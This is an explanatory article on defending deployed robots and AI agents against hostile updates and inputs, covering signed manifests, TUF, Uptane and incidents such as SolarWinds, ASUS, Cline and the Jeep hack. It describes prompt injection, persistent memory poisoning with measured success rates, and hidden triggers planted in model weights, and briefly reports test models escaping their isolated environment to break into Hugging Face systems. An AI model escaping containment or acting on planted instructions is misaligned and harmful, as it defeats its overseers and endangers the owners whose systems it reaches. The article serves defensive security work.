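# Protecting deployed robots and AI agents from hostile changes through updates and interfaces

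## What can be changed in a deployed machine, and who might change it

Robots, vehicles and software agents keep changing after deployment. (A software agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, such as handling email or writing code.) Makers release updates to fix faults and add abilities, and operators adjust settings. The machines also take in commands, messages and camera images from people and computers that the owner does not control. Protecting them means blocking hostile changes while still allowing wanted ones, usually without a person reviewing each change.

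The problem is older than AI. Changing the software in embedded systems, the small computers inside cars, phones and factory equipment, used to require a technician and a cable. Now a maker can send updates by radio to its whole fleet, meaning all the machines that one maker or operator updates and manages together. Anyone who successfully poses as the maker can do the same.

In silent repurposing, someone alters a deployed machine's behavior for their own benefit, but the machine carries on with its usual work. This is harder for an owner to notice than a breakdown. For example, a robot can copy its camera images to a stranger while still delivering pallets.

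### The parts of a warehouse robot

Mobile Industrial Robots, or MiR, makes self-driving carriers for warehouses, factories and hospitals. It also publishes a list of the places where it wants outsiders to look for security flaws. That list, Mobile Industrial Robots' *Product Security*, works well as an inventory of what someone could alter. With a few additions from other makers, the changeable parts are these:

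- Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware. On a MiR robot it sits in the onboard controllers, along with the bootloaders, the small programs that run first when the power comes on.
- The operating software runs on top of that: a Linux system, plus the maker's own programs for driving, mapping and talking to other computers.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. MiR's pallet jack learned from 1.2 million images, according to Automated Warehouse's *Mobile Industrial Robots launches MiR1200 autonomous pallet jack*. Ambi Robotics, which builds parcel-sorting robots, has described sending out upgraded models about once a month.
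- Settings include maps, missions, network details and user accounts. Changing them needs no new code, yet a different map sends the robot somewhere else.
- The cloud account or fleet login sits outside the robot altogether. SSI Schaefer's *Controls and software for AGVs and AMRs* describes the usual division of work: a warehouse system creates the transport orders, a fleet manager decides which vehicle takes which order, and software on the vehicle does the driving. Whoever controls the fleet manager can redirect the vehicles without touching one.
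- Safety limits set how fast the robot may go and how close it may come to a person. They normally live in a safety controller, a separate device that stops or limits a machine whatever its main software commands. On the mobile robots of ABB, laser scanners switch between protective zones depending on the vehicle's speed and load. The zones are themselves stored data, so they belong on the list too.

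Weights differ from the other changeable parts because nobody can read them the way an engineer reads a program. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a compromised update route could plant a hidden behaviour in a robot's weights. The behaviour would lie dormant until the robot's camera captured a particular scene, long after the update and far from where it was made. This example is illustrative, not a recorded incident. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) raises the same concern about maps and safety monitors, which also come from suppliers and could be altered before they arrive.

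For now, there is often older software between the model and the motors. Nomagic, a Polish-American firm, runs a vision-language-action model (one that turns camera images and written instructions into movements) on picking robots at a Swiss online retailer. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reported that the model alone falls short of 99.9% reliability, and that the company's conventional robotics code catches its errors and enforces safety. This code would presumably also limit some of the damage from a tampered model. But Nomagic's chief executive and chief scientist expect stronger models to make parts of the code unnecessary, and Nomagic (2026) advertises that new models "integrate automatically" into its fleet.

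### The parts of a software agent

An AI agent, like a robot, can be divided into parts. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents, lists the model, the tools, the memory and the skills, and notes that each gives an adversary a different way to attack. The model often runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can replace it without the agent's owner doing anything. Tools are functions the agent can call, for example to send a message, search a database or run a program. A skill or plugin is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that adds an ability.

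Standing instructions are text files that the agent reads at startup to learn how its owner likes things done. Persistent memory consists of notes that the agent stores and rereads in later sessions. Both are vulnerable because they are ordinary text. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent cannot tell an instruction its user wrote from one that a skill slipped into the same file. In personal agents modelled on the open-source program OpenClaw, memory and configuration are plain files with no integrity check, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026).

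An owner can open and read some of these files. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, distinguishes notes that users can see and edit from memory that the surrounding software manages in hidden folders. Few owners are likely to check those folders.

### Two kinds of channel

Hostile changes reach all these parts through two kinds of channel. An update channel is any route meant to deliver new code, models, plugins or settings to a machine. An interface channel is any route by which a machine receives commands or data while working, such as Bluetooth, a cloud account, text, speech or camera images.

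On February 17, 2026, somebody tampered with an update to the coding agent Cline. They used a compromised publishing token, a kind of password for programs, to release a new version of its command-line tool on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. According to OSV's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was that installing the update also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated agent. Every other file matched the previous genuine release, so Cline itself worked as before. The bad version stayed up for about eight hours. The company then published a clean one, revoked the token and, according to Miggo's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, moved to a publishing method that records which build system produced each release. Cline stresses that the update delivered no malicious code, and OpenClaw is indeed a legitimate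 program. Still, users got a second agent they didn't expect, and whoever held the token could have delivered malicious code instead.

An older robot case is a better example of an interface channel. NVD's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a safety controller that still had its factory password, which anyone could find in a manual. Someone who logged in could load an altered program and disable the stop that triggers when an object comes too close. The robot would still have navigated normally, so, as NVD warns, the change would be hard to detect before something happened. MITRE's *CVE-2020-10276* identifies the robot as the MiR100. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU57189 Improper access control in Mobile Industrial Robots products* (2021) adds that the attacker had to be on the local network and that the problem affected only robots shipped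 before June 2020. It lists no public exploit, so this was a weakness rather than a known attack. The login could also be classed as an update channel, since programs were loaded through it.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* connects the rogue Cline release to a flaw that the researcher Adnan Khan had found in an AI agent that Cline used to sort incoming bug reports. The flaw allowed prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text, speech or images that it should treat only as data. If the token leaked this way, an attack through one machine's interface gave access to the update channel for many others.

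### Hijacks that end and changes that last

Some hijacks end when the input is gone. A misleading sign stops affecting a robot once the robot has driven past it, and a planted sentence in an email usually stops affecting an agent when its session closes. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) specifies that this holds for agents without persistent memory. Replaced firmware and poisoned notes, however, survive a restart, and a skill's additions to a standing-instruction file can remain after the skill is uninstalled.

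Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured how often a hostile request in one session leaves a lasting change in an agent. They built a simulated agent with memory, files and tools for shopping, travel and finance, and ran 486 test cases on five models. In each case, the agent first received a hostile request through its normal inputs. The researchers then closed the session, kept only what the agent had stored, and opened a new session with an innocent request.

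| Stage | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent stored the planted content | 77.4% |
| A later session loaded it, once stored | 86.3% |
| It changed the agent's behaviour, once loaded | 64.6% |
| All three stages together | 41.9% |

Planted false facts took effect in 73.6% of cases, attempts to redirect the agent's actions in 35.5%, and attempts to shift its preferences in 6.8%. The five models tested did not include the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the exact rates may not apply to those. Among the tested models, greater ability did not protect against these attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most susceptible in all three settings, while the small Llama-3.1-8B readily stored planted content but often failed to act on it.

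Robots are starting to keep memories as well, but there is little research on attacks against those memories. Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, 2026) gathered 58 studies of attacks on robots run by large AI models and found only two that directly addressed context and memory. They caution that such counts measure how much attention researchers have paid to a type of attack, not how dangerous it is.

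### What a digital signature proves

Most defences of the update channel rest on two pieces of mathematics, hashes and digital signatures.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash, and guessing would take around 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number. A user can therefore check whether a file has changed by comparing its hash with the correct one, provided the correct one came from a safe source. An attacker who can replace both the file and the hash published beside it can defeat this check.

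Digital signatures deal with that gap. The sender keeps a secret number, the signing key, and gives out a matching public key that every device can store. To sign a file m, the sender computes its hash H(m) and combines it with the signing key to produce a signature s. The device computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check s against that hash. The check succeeds only if s came from the matching signing key and every bit of the file is unchanged.

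A valid signature proves that something with access to the signing key signed exactly this file. It does not prove that the maker signed it willingly or that the contents are safe, since a flawed or sabotaged program can be signed as validly as a good one. It also does not prove that the file is current. In a rollback attack, an adversary makes a device install an old, correctly signed version that has known flaws. Finally, a valid signature does not show that the device is still running the signed file an hour later.

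Code signing is also fairly recent in parts of this industry. RoboticsTomorrow's *MiR Introduces New Software for Smoother, Smarter and Faster Performance* (2022) lists it among the new security features MiR announced in June 2022.

Signatures help much less on the interface channel. A label on a box carries no signature, and an email from its genuine sender can still contain text planted by somebody else. Checking an input's bits cannot establish what the input has the authority to change. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot needs to know this about a sign even when it reads the sign correctly.

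### Who might make the change

A nearby stranger has no account, only a position within radio range or in view of the cameras. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) assumes an adversary who is on the same Wi-Fi network or within reach of the robot's own hotspot, and who has downloaded the public phone app and taken it apart. Getting this close is easier with humanoid robots, because they work in hospitals and public venues where anyone can walk up to them, as Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) observe in *SoK*. They knew of no major public attack on humanoids at the time, though researchers have demonstrated takeovers of robots from the Chinese maker Unitree.

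Someone who steals a working password, token or signing key can be on another continent, and the machine or registry will still accept them as the rightful holder. The scale of the harm depends on what the credential gives access to. The default password on a MiR100 exposed one robot at a time, while the misuse of Cline's token affected everyone who installed the new version.

Insiders may already have the access they need for an attack. An engineer at the manufacturer may have access to the source code, the training data and the computers that build each release, and perhaps the authority to have a release signed. An employee of the robot's owner sees less of the code but has physical access to the machine and may know the fleet login. Many studies deliberately exclude insiders. The phone-app study, for example, treats the cloud service and the robot's internal hardware as trustworthy.

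The maker already has everything it needs to change its machines: the signing key, the update servers and a standing connection to the whole fleet. It might act for its own commercial reasons or because a government compels it. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to create special software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Only Apple could sign the software, and with that signature it would have passed every signature check. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. Makers often also decide whether owners may refuse an update, and owners may be unable to return to the previous version.

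Another AI system starts with the tools, passwords and network connections its operator gave it, and any channel through which other machines accept its input, such as messages between robots or a shared memory. It may then gain more access by itself, as in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An AI system can also carry out a person's instructions without any aim of its own. According to SafeDep, people whose only access was filing bug reports could give instructions to Cline's bug-sorting agent.

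## How a device checks an update before installing it

An update lets someone else run new code on a machine from a distance. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) calls this "essentially authorized remote code execution". Much therefore depends on how the device decides what is authorized. The document, RFC 9019, describes how an update gets from the maker to the device. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), or RFC 9124, lists the information that should travel with an update and the attack that each item prevents. Both are advisory documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF had small connected devices such as sensors in mind, but a robot contains several computers of that size, and the same checks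 work on larger ones.

### From the maker's computer to the restarted robot

Suppose a maker wants to update a warehouse robot's firmware from version 14 to version 15. The maker's engineers build the new file, and a program computes its hash. The hash goes into a manifest, which describes the update's contents, version and intended devices. The maker signs the manifest rather than the file. Because the manifest contains the file's hash, one signature protects both, and the robot has only that one to verify.

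The maker then hands the file and manifest to the robot's operator. Under RFC 9019, the operator decides whether to put the firmware on the update server and start the rollout, and the people who write the firmware cannot do so themselves. This separation disappears if the maker also operates the fleet. The server notifies the robot of a new update, or the robot periodically checks for one.

The robot can download and check the manifest before requesting the much larger firmware file. Once it has the file, it computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they match, the robot stores the new file next to the old one and restarts. During the restart, the bootloader verifies the file again in case someone swapped it after the first check. The robot then runs version 15 and reports this to the operator's server.

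The signed manifest protects the file whether it arrives over Wi-Fi, over Bluetooth or on a USB stick. Someone who takes over a server along the way can therefore withhold updates but can't alter them, unless that server can also use the signing key.

### The unfinished manifest format

RFC 9124 lists what a manifest should contain but not how to encode it as bytes. A third IETF document, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), defines a compact format that small devices can read. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved it as a Proposed Standard, the first level of formal internet standard. According to the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's documents, it joined the publication queue on February 25, 2025. In July 2026 the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page still listed it as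 "Blocked". The format refers to several companion documents that have to be ready first, and one of them, on managing updates, still needed revision in July. Meanwhile, makers can follow the draft or put the same information into their own format.

A manifest in this format works like a short script, with commands to compare a number with the device's own, copy a file, check a hash or start a program. A hostile manifest could do damage before any firmware arrived, so the draft requires the device to verify the manifest's signature before interpreting the rest of it.

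### What each check prevents

The signature check blocks files from unknown sources. To perform it, the robot needs the maker's public key, stored where an intruder cannot change it. Without the check, anyone who can deliver a file to the robot can take complete control of it. The robot must also restrict what each signer can change. For example, a supplier that provides maps should not be able to replace the motor firmware, even with a valid signature.

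The code that verifies signatures can be harder to update than the rest of the device's software. Makers generally leave at least a small part of the bootloader unchanged for the life of the device, because a failed update there could stop the device from starting. But quantum computers may break today's common signature methods, so RFC 9019 recommends that permanent bootloader code use methods designed to resist quantum attacks. In 2021 it gave roughly 2030 as the worst-case date for such attacks, which is well within the working life of many industrial robots.

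The hash check detects any change to the file itself, whether caused by an attacker or a bad connection. Moran and colleagues add that the hash should cover all the storage space reserved for the firmware, including the unused part. Otherwise, someone could append their own code to a genuine file and use it later by exploiting another flaw. The manifest also contains the file's size, so the robot can stop downloading once it has received that much data.

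A device needs to check that an update is meant for its type, because a maker may sign firmware for dozens of products with the same key. A genuine file for one model would then pass both the signature and the hash check on another. It might cause minor faults or open a security hole on a similar model, and it would probably stop a very different one from working. RFC 9124 recommends identifying the vendor and the class of device by number, since companies often change a product's hardware without changing its name. A maker that leaves out the class number needs a separate trusted key for each class of device.

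To stop rollback attacks, which use old but genuine versions, the maker gives each new manifest a higher sequence number than the last. The device remembers the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. This number is separate from the firmware version, so if version 15 is faulty, the maker can sign a new manifest for version 14 with a higher sequence number, and the robots will accept it. An outsider with a saved copy of version 14 can't do this, because its original manifest has a lower sequence number.

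### A worked example

A hypothetical model A robot runs version 14, whose manifest has sequence number 35. The maker has just released version 15, whose manifest has sequence number 36. The robot checks the signature first, then the sequence number, the device type and finally the hash. These checks come from RFC 9124.

| Update offered | Signature | Sequence number | Device type | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
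| Altered version 15, original manifest | Valid | 36, higher than 35 | Model A | **Rejected:** file does not match |
| Altered version 15, manifest rewritten to match | **Rejected:** invalid | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Genuine version 12 | Valid | **Rejected:** 31, lower than 35 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Genuine file for model B | Valid | 52, higher than 35 | **Rejected:** wrong model | Not reached |
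| Genuine version 15 | Valid | 36, higher than 35 | Model A | Matches, so the robot installs it |

If an attacker alters the firmware, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest, and changing the manifest to match would invalidate the signature. Version 12 and the model B file are harder to catch because the maker signed both and nobody has altered them. A robot that checked only signatures and hashes would install either one.

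Sequence numbers don't fully protect a machine that has been offline. Suppose a spare robot is still running version 12, and an attacker sends it a genuine copy of version 13, which has a flaw that the maker fixed in version 14. The robot accepts the update because 13 is higher than 12. If the manifest includes an expiry date, the robot can reject version 13 after that date, provided its clock is trustworthy. An attacker who can set the clock back can make the expired update pass the check. RFC 9124 makes expiry optional and warns makers against setting an expiry date on their final release, because owners could no longer reinstall the firmware after that date.

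A robot's main computer and its motor controllers have to agree on what each command means, so updating only one could cause trouble. A manifest can therefore list other manifests that the update depends on, identifying each by its hash. An update that contains only the differences from an earlier version also needs that exact version to be present. RFC 9019 describes it as difficult to replace the firmware on several processors in a single step, so that either all change or none do.

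### The owner's approval

An update can pass all these checks and still be unwelcome. Moran and colleagues count unapproved changes to a device's behaviour as a threat if they come from anyone other than the owner or an operator the owner has hired. In their example, a maker removes a feature that a customer relied on for safety, perhaps without knowing that anyone used it that way.

RFC 9019 suggests programming the device to reject firmware unless both the maker and the operator have signed it. A hospital could then test a new version on one robot before signing it for the rest. This would also give the owner some protection against a maker that acts under pressure or for its own benefit. However, urgent security fixes would also have to wait for the hospital's signature, and that signature adds little protection if the hospital signs every update without checking it.

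### Why devices keep a second copy

Updates can also fail without an attacker, for example because the battery runs out while the device is writing the file or because a bug crashes the new version at startup. With a thousand robots in forty warehouses, sending a technician to each one is impractical. RFC 9019 therefore requires devices to survive an interrupted update, and it describes two ways to recover from firmware that does not work: starting another valid copy already on the device, or fetching a new one.

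In one common arrangement, the storage has two slots. Version 14 runs from slot A while the robot writes version 15 into slot B. After the restart, the bootloader tries slot B. If version 15 crashes or stops responding, the bootloader goes back to slot A, where version 14 is still intact. Devices with little storage may instead keep a small recovery program that can only download and install firmware.

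The second copy conflicts somewhat with rollback protection because it is an older version. An attacker who can make version 15 crash may be able to return the robot to version 14, with any flaws that version 15 was meant to fix. The draft by Moran and colleagues leaves this choice to the maker. A device must pick the latest valid manifest it has, and if that version fails, it may try the next latest. For the most sensitive software, the draft suggests that refusing to start may be better than returning to an older version. A maker can also keep version 14 available only until version 15 has run properly for a while, then raise the lowest sequence number that the device accepts. This seems a sensible compromise for most robots, though it doesn't help with a bug that shows up a month later.

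### The Jeep that accepted unsigned firmware

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) shows what can happen when a car lacks one of these checks. Valasek and Miller had already controlled parts of other cars through a physical connection, and carmakers had replied that an attacker would need to be inside the vehicle. The two researchers then set out to do it remotely. After comparing the designs of many models, they bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had many wireless connections, many computer-controlled driving features and a simple internal network.

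The car's entertainment unit had two processors. One ran the radio and the mobile connection, and it couldn't send commands to the steering or brakes. The other could send messages on the car's internal network. The first processor could install new firmware on the second, which didn't check for a signature, so anyone who controlled the first could also control the second. The unit also had a service that other devices on the same mobile network could reach without a password. Together, these flaws let the researchers interfere with steering and braking remotely, mostly at low speeds.

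The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about the open service in October 2014 and about the reprogrammable chip in March 2015. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on July 16, 2015, and recalled 1.4 million vehicles eight days later. The researchers had estimated from a network scan that 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), the update closed the exposed services, and a change to the mobile network on July 23 blocked remote access without any action by owners. Fiat Chrysler knew of no malicious use. Neither account mentions a new signature check on the second processor, so the repair may only have blocked the route to that chip.

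Owners had to install the patch themselves or visit a dealer. A year later, the same researchers gained more control over the same Jeep's steering, this time with a laptop plugged into its diagnostic port. According to Digital Trends' *Jeep hackers return with new tricks*, Fiat Chrysler replied that the car had received the recall update but that someone had since "altered [it] back to an older level of software". Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reported that the company called the attack "highly unlikely" to work on the latest software. If the company was right about the older software, the car also lacked effective rollback protection, at least against someone inside it.

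### A factory robot and a Tesla

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, looked for similar weaknesses in a factory arm made by ABB. They worked out how its parts communicated, then tested whether an intruder could break each of three basic requirements they had set for the robot: sensing accurately, carrying out its program correctly and keeping its operators safe.

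When the robot started up, parts of its controller, including the handheld terminal that operators use, loaded their software from the main computer without verifying a signature. An intruder who controlled the main computer could therefore also change what the operator saw, for example by showing the motors as off when they were on. In another experiment, the researchers altered stored control settings and the arm strayed from its intended line. A factory might not notice a small error like this until its products failed. ABB released corrected software for flaws that the team reported. Fixing known ways into the main computer helps, but parts that load its software without checking it remain exposed to the next flaw found there.

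In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, showed that it could remotely apply a moving Model S's brakes. The car first had to connect to a hostile Wi-Fi hotspot and open a web page. Nie, Liu and Du (2017) later explained in *Free-Fall* that the team went from the browser to the gateway, a small computer that separates the car's screen and internet connection from its driving systems, and replaced the gateway's firmware. As in the Jeep, a computer meant to act as a barrier accepted code from the side it was supposed to guard against, until Tesla itself added the missing check.

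Tesla fixed the browser flaw and began requiring its own signature on new firmware for the computers on the car's internal network. Greenberg (2016), in *Tesla Responds to Chinese Hack With a Major Security Upgrade*, reported that the company had been working on code signing for months and sped it up after Keen's warning. Tesla sent the update wirelessly within about ten days of hearing from the researchers, so owners didn't need to visit a dealer.

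The following year Keen got into the gateway again, using a flaw that let the team bypass the signature check. The team described the flaw at a security conference in 2018. Tesla fixed this one with a software update too.

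## Signing keys and update servers when the sender is compromised

Tesla's signature check protects a car only while nobody outside Tesla can use the company's signing key. A hostile file signed with the maker's real key can pass every check described in the previous section. An attacker can produce such a file by stealing the key or by getting the maker's own systems to sign the file.

### ASUS and SolarWinds

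ASUS laptops came with a program called Live Update, which fetched new drivers and firmware. From June to November 2018, attackers used ASUS's own update servers to distribute an altered version of this program, signed with genuine ASUS certificates. The security company Kaspersky, which discovered the attack in January 2019 and made it public that year as Operation ShadowHammer, found the altered program on more than 57,000 of its customers' computers and estimated that it had reached over a million computers. Very few of these were targets. The program compared each computer's network address with built-in lists of about 600 addresses and fetched further malicious code only if it found a match. On all other computers, the updater worked normally but contained a dormant backdoor. ASUS released a clean version with additional verification of updates in March 2019.

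SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Attackers got into the computers that built Orion. According to a 2021 analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, their malicious software replaced a source file while a build was running and restored the original afterwards. Engineers checking the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the finished program as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed the affected versions, released between March and June 2020. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used this access against far fewer of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

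Replacing a stolen key stops the thief from signing more files. It would not have helped SolarWinds, which would have signed the next sabotaged build with the new key.

### One key in many lamps

Philips Hue smart bulbs used one secret key, rather than separate signing and public keys, to both create and verify the proof that firmware was genuine. Every bulb of the same type contained that key. Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues (2017), in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, recovered it by measuring the power that bulbs in their laboratory used, and could then make firmware that other bulbs of that type would accept.

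A separate flaw let the researchers take control of lamps from much farther away than the design allowed. In one test they took over a few lamps in an office building from a drone about 350 metres away. They did not release a self-spreading attack, but they calculated that roughly 15,000 lamps scattered across a city the size of Paris would let an infection spread from lamp to lamp through most of the city. Philips fixed the range flaw with an update in October 2016. A robot maker should expect somebody to buy one of its robots and take it apart, so nothing stored in that robot should be enough to sign firmware for the others.

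### Dividing the power to sign

The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is a specification for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software. Google's experimental operating system uses a modified form of it, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*. TUF splits the job of the signed manifest among four roles, each with its own keys:

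- The targets role signs a list of the available files, with their hashes and sizes. It can let a supplier sign for some of the files, for example only the motor firmware.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all the targets lists, so that nobody can combine parts of different releases.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement containing the hash of the latest snapshot. An automated process renews the statement often, so its key has to be on a computer connected to the network.
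- The root role signs the list of keys that count for each role, including its own. Its keys should stay offline, for example on hardware tokens in separate safes.

Each role also has a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign its list before a device accepts it. One design principle of The Update Framework is that "Trust should not be granted forever," so every list has an expiry date.

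When a robot checks for updates, it first looks for a newer root list, then fetches the timestamp statement, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the file. Each item must match the one before it, and the robot stops if a signature is missing or a list has expired. If somebody blocks the connection, the robot can't update, but it detects that its information is out of date.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
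|---|---|
| A download server without keys | Can withhold updates until the robot notices that its lists have expired |
| The timestamp key and the robot's connection | Can keep the robot on an old release for longer, until the snapshot expires |
| The snapshot key | Nothing without the timestamp key as well |
| Enough targets keys | Can describe a hostile file, but needs the snapshot and timestamp roles to make robots accept it |
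| Some root keys, fewer than the threshold | Nothing, and the other keyholders can revoke the stolen keys |
| Enough root keys | Can appoint new keys for every role and install anything |

To replace root keys, the maker publishes a new root list signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A robot that has spent three years in storage can work through the intermediate lists one at a time until it reaches the current keys. This method fails once a thief has enough root keys, because the thief can publish new lists too. TUF's specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

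A thief with the online keys can also use rollback protection to block updates by publishing lists with very high version numbers. Devices would then reject the maker's genuine updates as old. TUF handles this by having devices delete their stored timestamp and snapshot lists when the root role replaces the stolen keys.

The division only works if the keys are stored separately. Python's *PEP 458*, a proposal for using TUF on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, keeps the keys that sign individual packages online because developers expect their uploads to be available immediately. According to the proposal, using different online keys for different roles would add little benefit, since an intruder on PyPI's servers would probably get them all. That intruder could then distribute malicious packages until the offline keyholders stepped in or their lists expired. Python (2014)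 proposed adding developers' own signatures, made with keys that PyPI does not hold. A robot maker may release firmware only a few times a year, so it can more easily keep its targets keys offline and have people bring them out for each release.

PEP 458 suggests destroying some offline keys as soon as they have signed their one list. Nobody can steal them afterwards, and the root role can authorize new ones if the list has to change.

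The server software also needs protection. X41 D-Sec's *Code Review of RSTUF* (2025), an audit of one TUF server program, judged the program's security strong for a system of its size, but operators had to add their own login checks and limits on the number of requests.

### How much a threshold helps

Suppose a maker has three keys, and a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If an update must be signed with any two of the keys, the thief needs to steal at least two. The chance of stealing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance of stealing all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The total is 0.725%, about a seventh of the 5% risk with a single key.

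The same sum gives the risk for other rules, including some that Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, uses as examples in its deployment advice:

| Signatures required | Yearly chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.048% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.0015% |
| 2 of 3, with all three on one server | 5%, if that is the chance of a break-in |

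Uptane suggests requiring signatures from 5 of 8 root keys and 3 of 4 targets keys. For a supplier's keys, it accepts 1 of 2, so that the supplier can still sign after losing one. An attacker can then sign with either key, which makes a successful theft almost twice as likely as with a single key. Requiring 2 of 3 would also let the supplier sign after losing one key, and would be safer for any supplier that can manage three.

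The weakest assumption behind these numbers is that the keys are compromised independently. If all three keys are on one server, whoever breaks in gets all of them and the threshold adds no protection. Less obvious connections matter too, such as three hardware tokens with the same flaw or one administrator who can reach all three safes. If such a shared failure has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the total risk for the 2-of-3 rule rises from 0.725% to about 1.7%. Most of that risk comes from the shared failure, which adding more keys of the same kind would barely reduce.

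A robot may work for 15 years, which gives a thief more time to steal keys. If the maker replaces all three keys every year, a thief has to steal two in the same year, and the chance of this happening at least once in 15 years is about 10%. If the maker never replaces them and never notices a theft, the thief can steal two keys years apart, and the chance rises to about 55%. Replacing keys regularly may therefore protect a long-lived machine more than raising the threshold slightly.

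### Two repositories for vehicles

A car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. With millions of cars, the decision about which update goes to which car has to be automated, using keys that are online. Uptane separates this decision from the approval of the software.

An Image repository holds all the firmware, along with lists signed by the carmaker or its suppliers. People control it, and they can keep its most important keys offline. A Director repository keeps a database of every vehicle and the software on each of its computers. When a car reports what it is running, the Director signs a list of what that car should install. The car's main update computer fetches the lists from both repositories and accepts an image only if the lists match.

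An attacker who takes over only the Director therefore can't introduce new software. They can still withhold updates or choose genuine images that don't work together. They can also choose old versions, unless the carmaker gives each image a release counter, a number that must not go down. Uptane recommends these counters but does not require them.

Taking over only the Image repository should not be enough either, because the Director must also list the hostile image. But Uptane's deployment advice treats this as the more serious case and warns that attackers could tamper with images undetected, which seems to conflict with the rule that both lists must match. The likely explanation is that the Director signs automatically, so it would also sign for a hostile image that got into its database.

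Some computers in a car are too slow to check both sets of lists, so Uptane lets them check only one list from the Director, which weakens the protection considerably. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) used software to search for ways around Uptane's protections. They tested eight security properties against nine situations, from no attacker to one with many stolen keys, and their tools finished 69 of the 72 combinations. They found the five known weaknesses and six new ones. An attacker with stolen Director keys and access to the car's internal network could install any software on a computer that makes only the shorter check. One new weakness came from unclear wording about what a computer should do when it cannot get a trustworthy time. The organisation behind the standard confirmed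 the findings and proposed changes to the documents.

Recovery from a break-in is slow. Uptane recommends using the offline root keys to replace the stolen keys and then updating all affected vehicles by hand, perhaps at a dealership. Computers that make only the shorter check have no secure way to replace keys over the air, and the carmaker should inspect the vehicles for safety anyway.

### Checking the build and publishing each release

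Uptane does not cover sabotage of the build system, so it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. TUF has the same gap. Requiring signatures from several keyholders doesn't help if they all sign the same sabotaged file. In the public discussion of *PEP 458*, one participant objected that the proposal does not protect against malicious packages published through the legitimate route. Poisoned plugins can reach software agents the same way.

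Scudo, an addition to Uptane, tries to close this gap using a system called in-toto. Each step in making the software, such as fetching the source code, compiling it and testing it, produces a signed record of what went in and what came out. A later check can detect whether a file was changed between steps. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution* (2023) reported that the Uptane community supported Scudo, and according to Uptane, SolarWinds adopted in-toto during its recovery. However, the records can't be trusted if the computers that make them are compromised. For example, a compromised compiler could take in the correct source code, put out a hostile program and sign an accurate-looking record of both.

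Reproducible builds address that case. Compiling the same source code twice usually gives slightly different files, for example because each contains the time of the build. If engineers remove the causes of these differences, anyone with the same source code and tools can produce an identical file. SolarWinds could then have built Orion on a second, separately managed system and compared the hashes of the two files. The hashes would have differed unless the attackers had got into both systems. The comparison can't detect hostile code in the source itself, because both builds would contain it. Outsiders would also find it harder to check robot software this way, since most makers keep their source code secret, though a maker could let an independent laboratory do the comparison.

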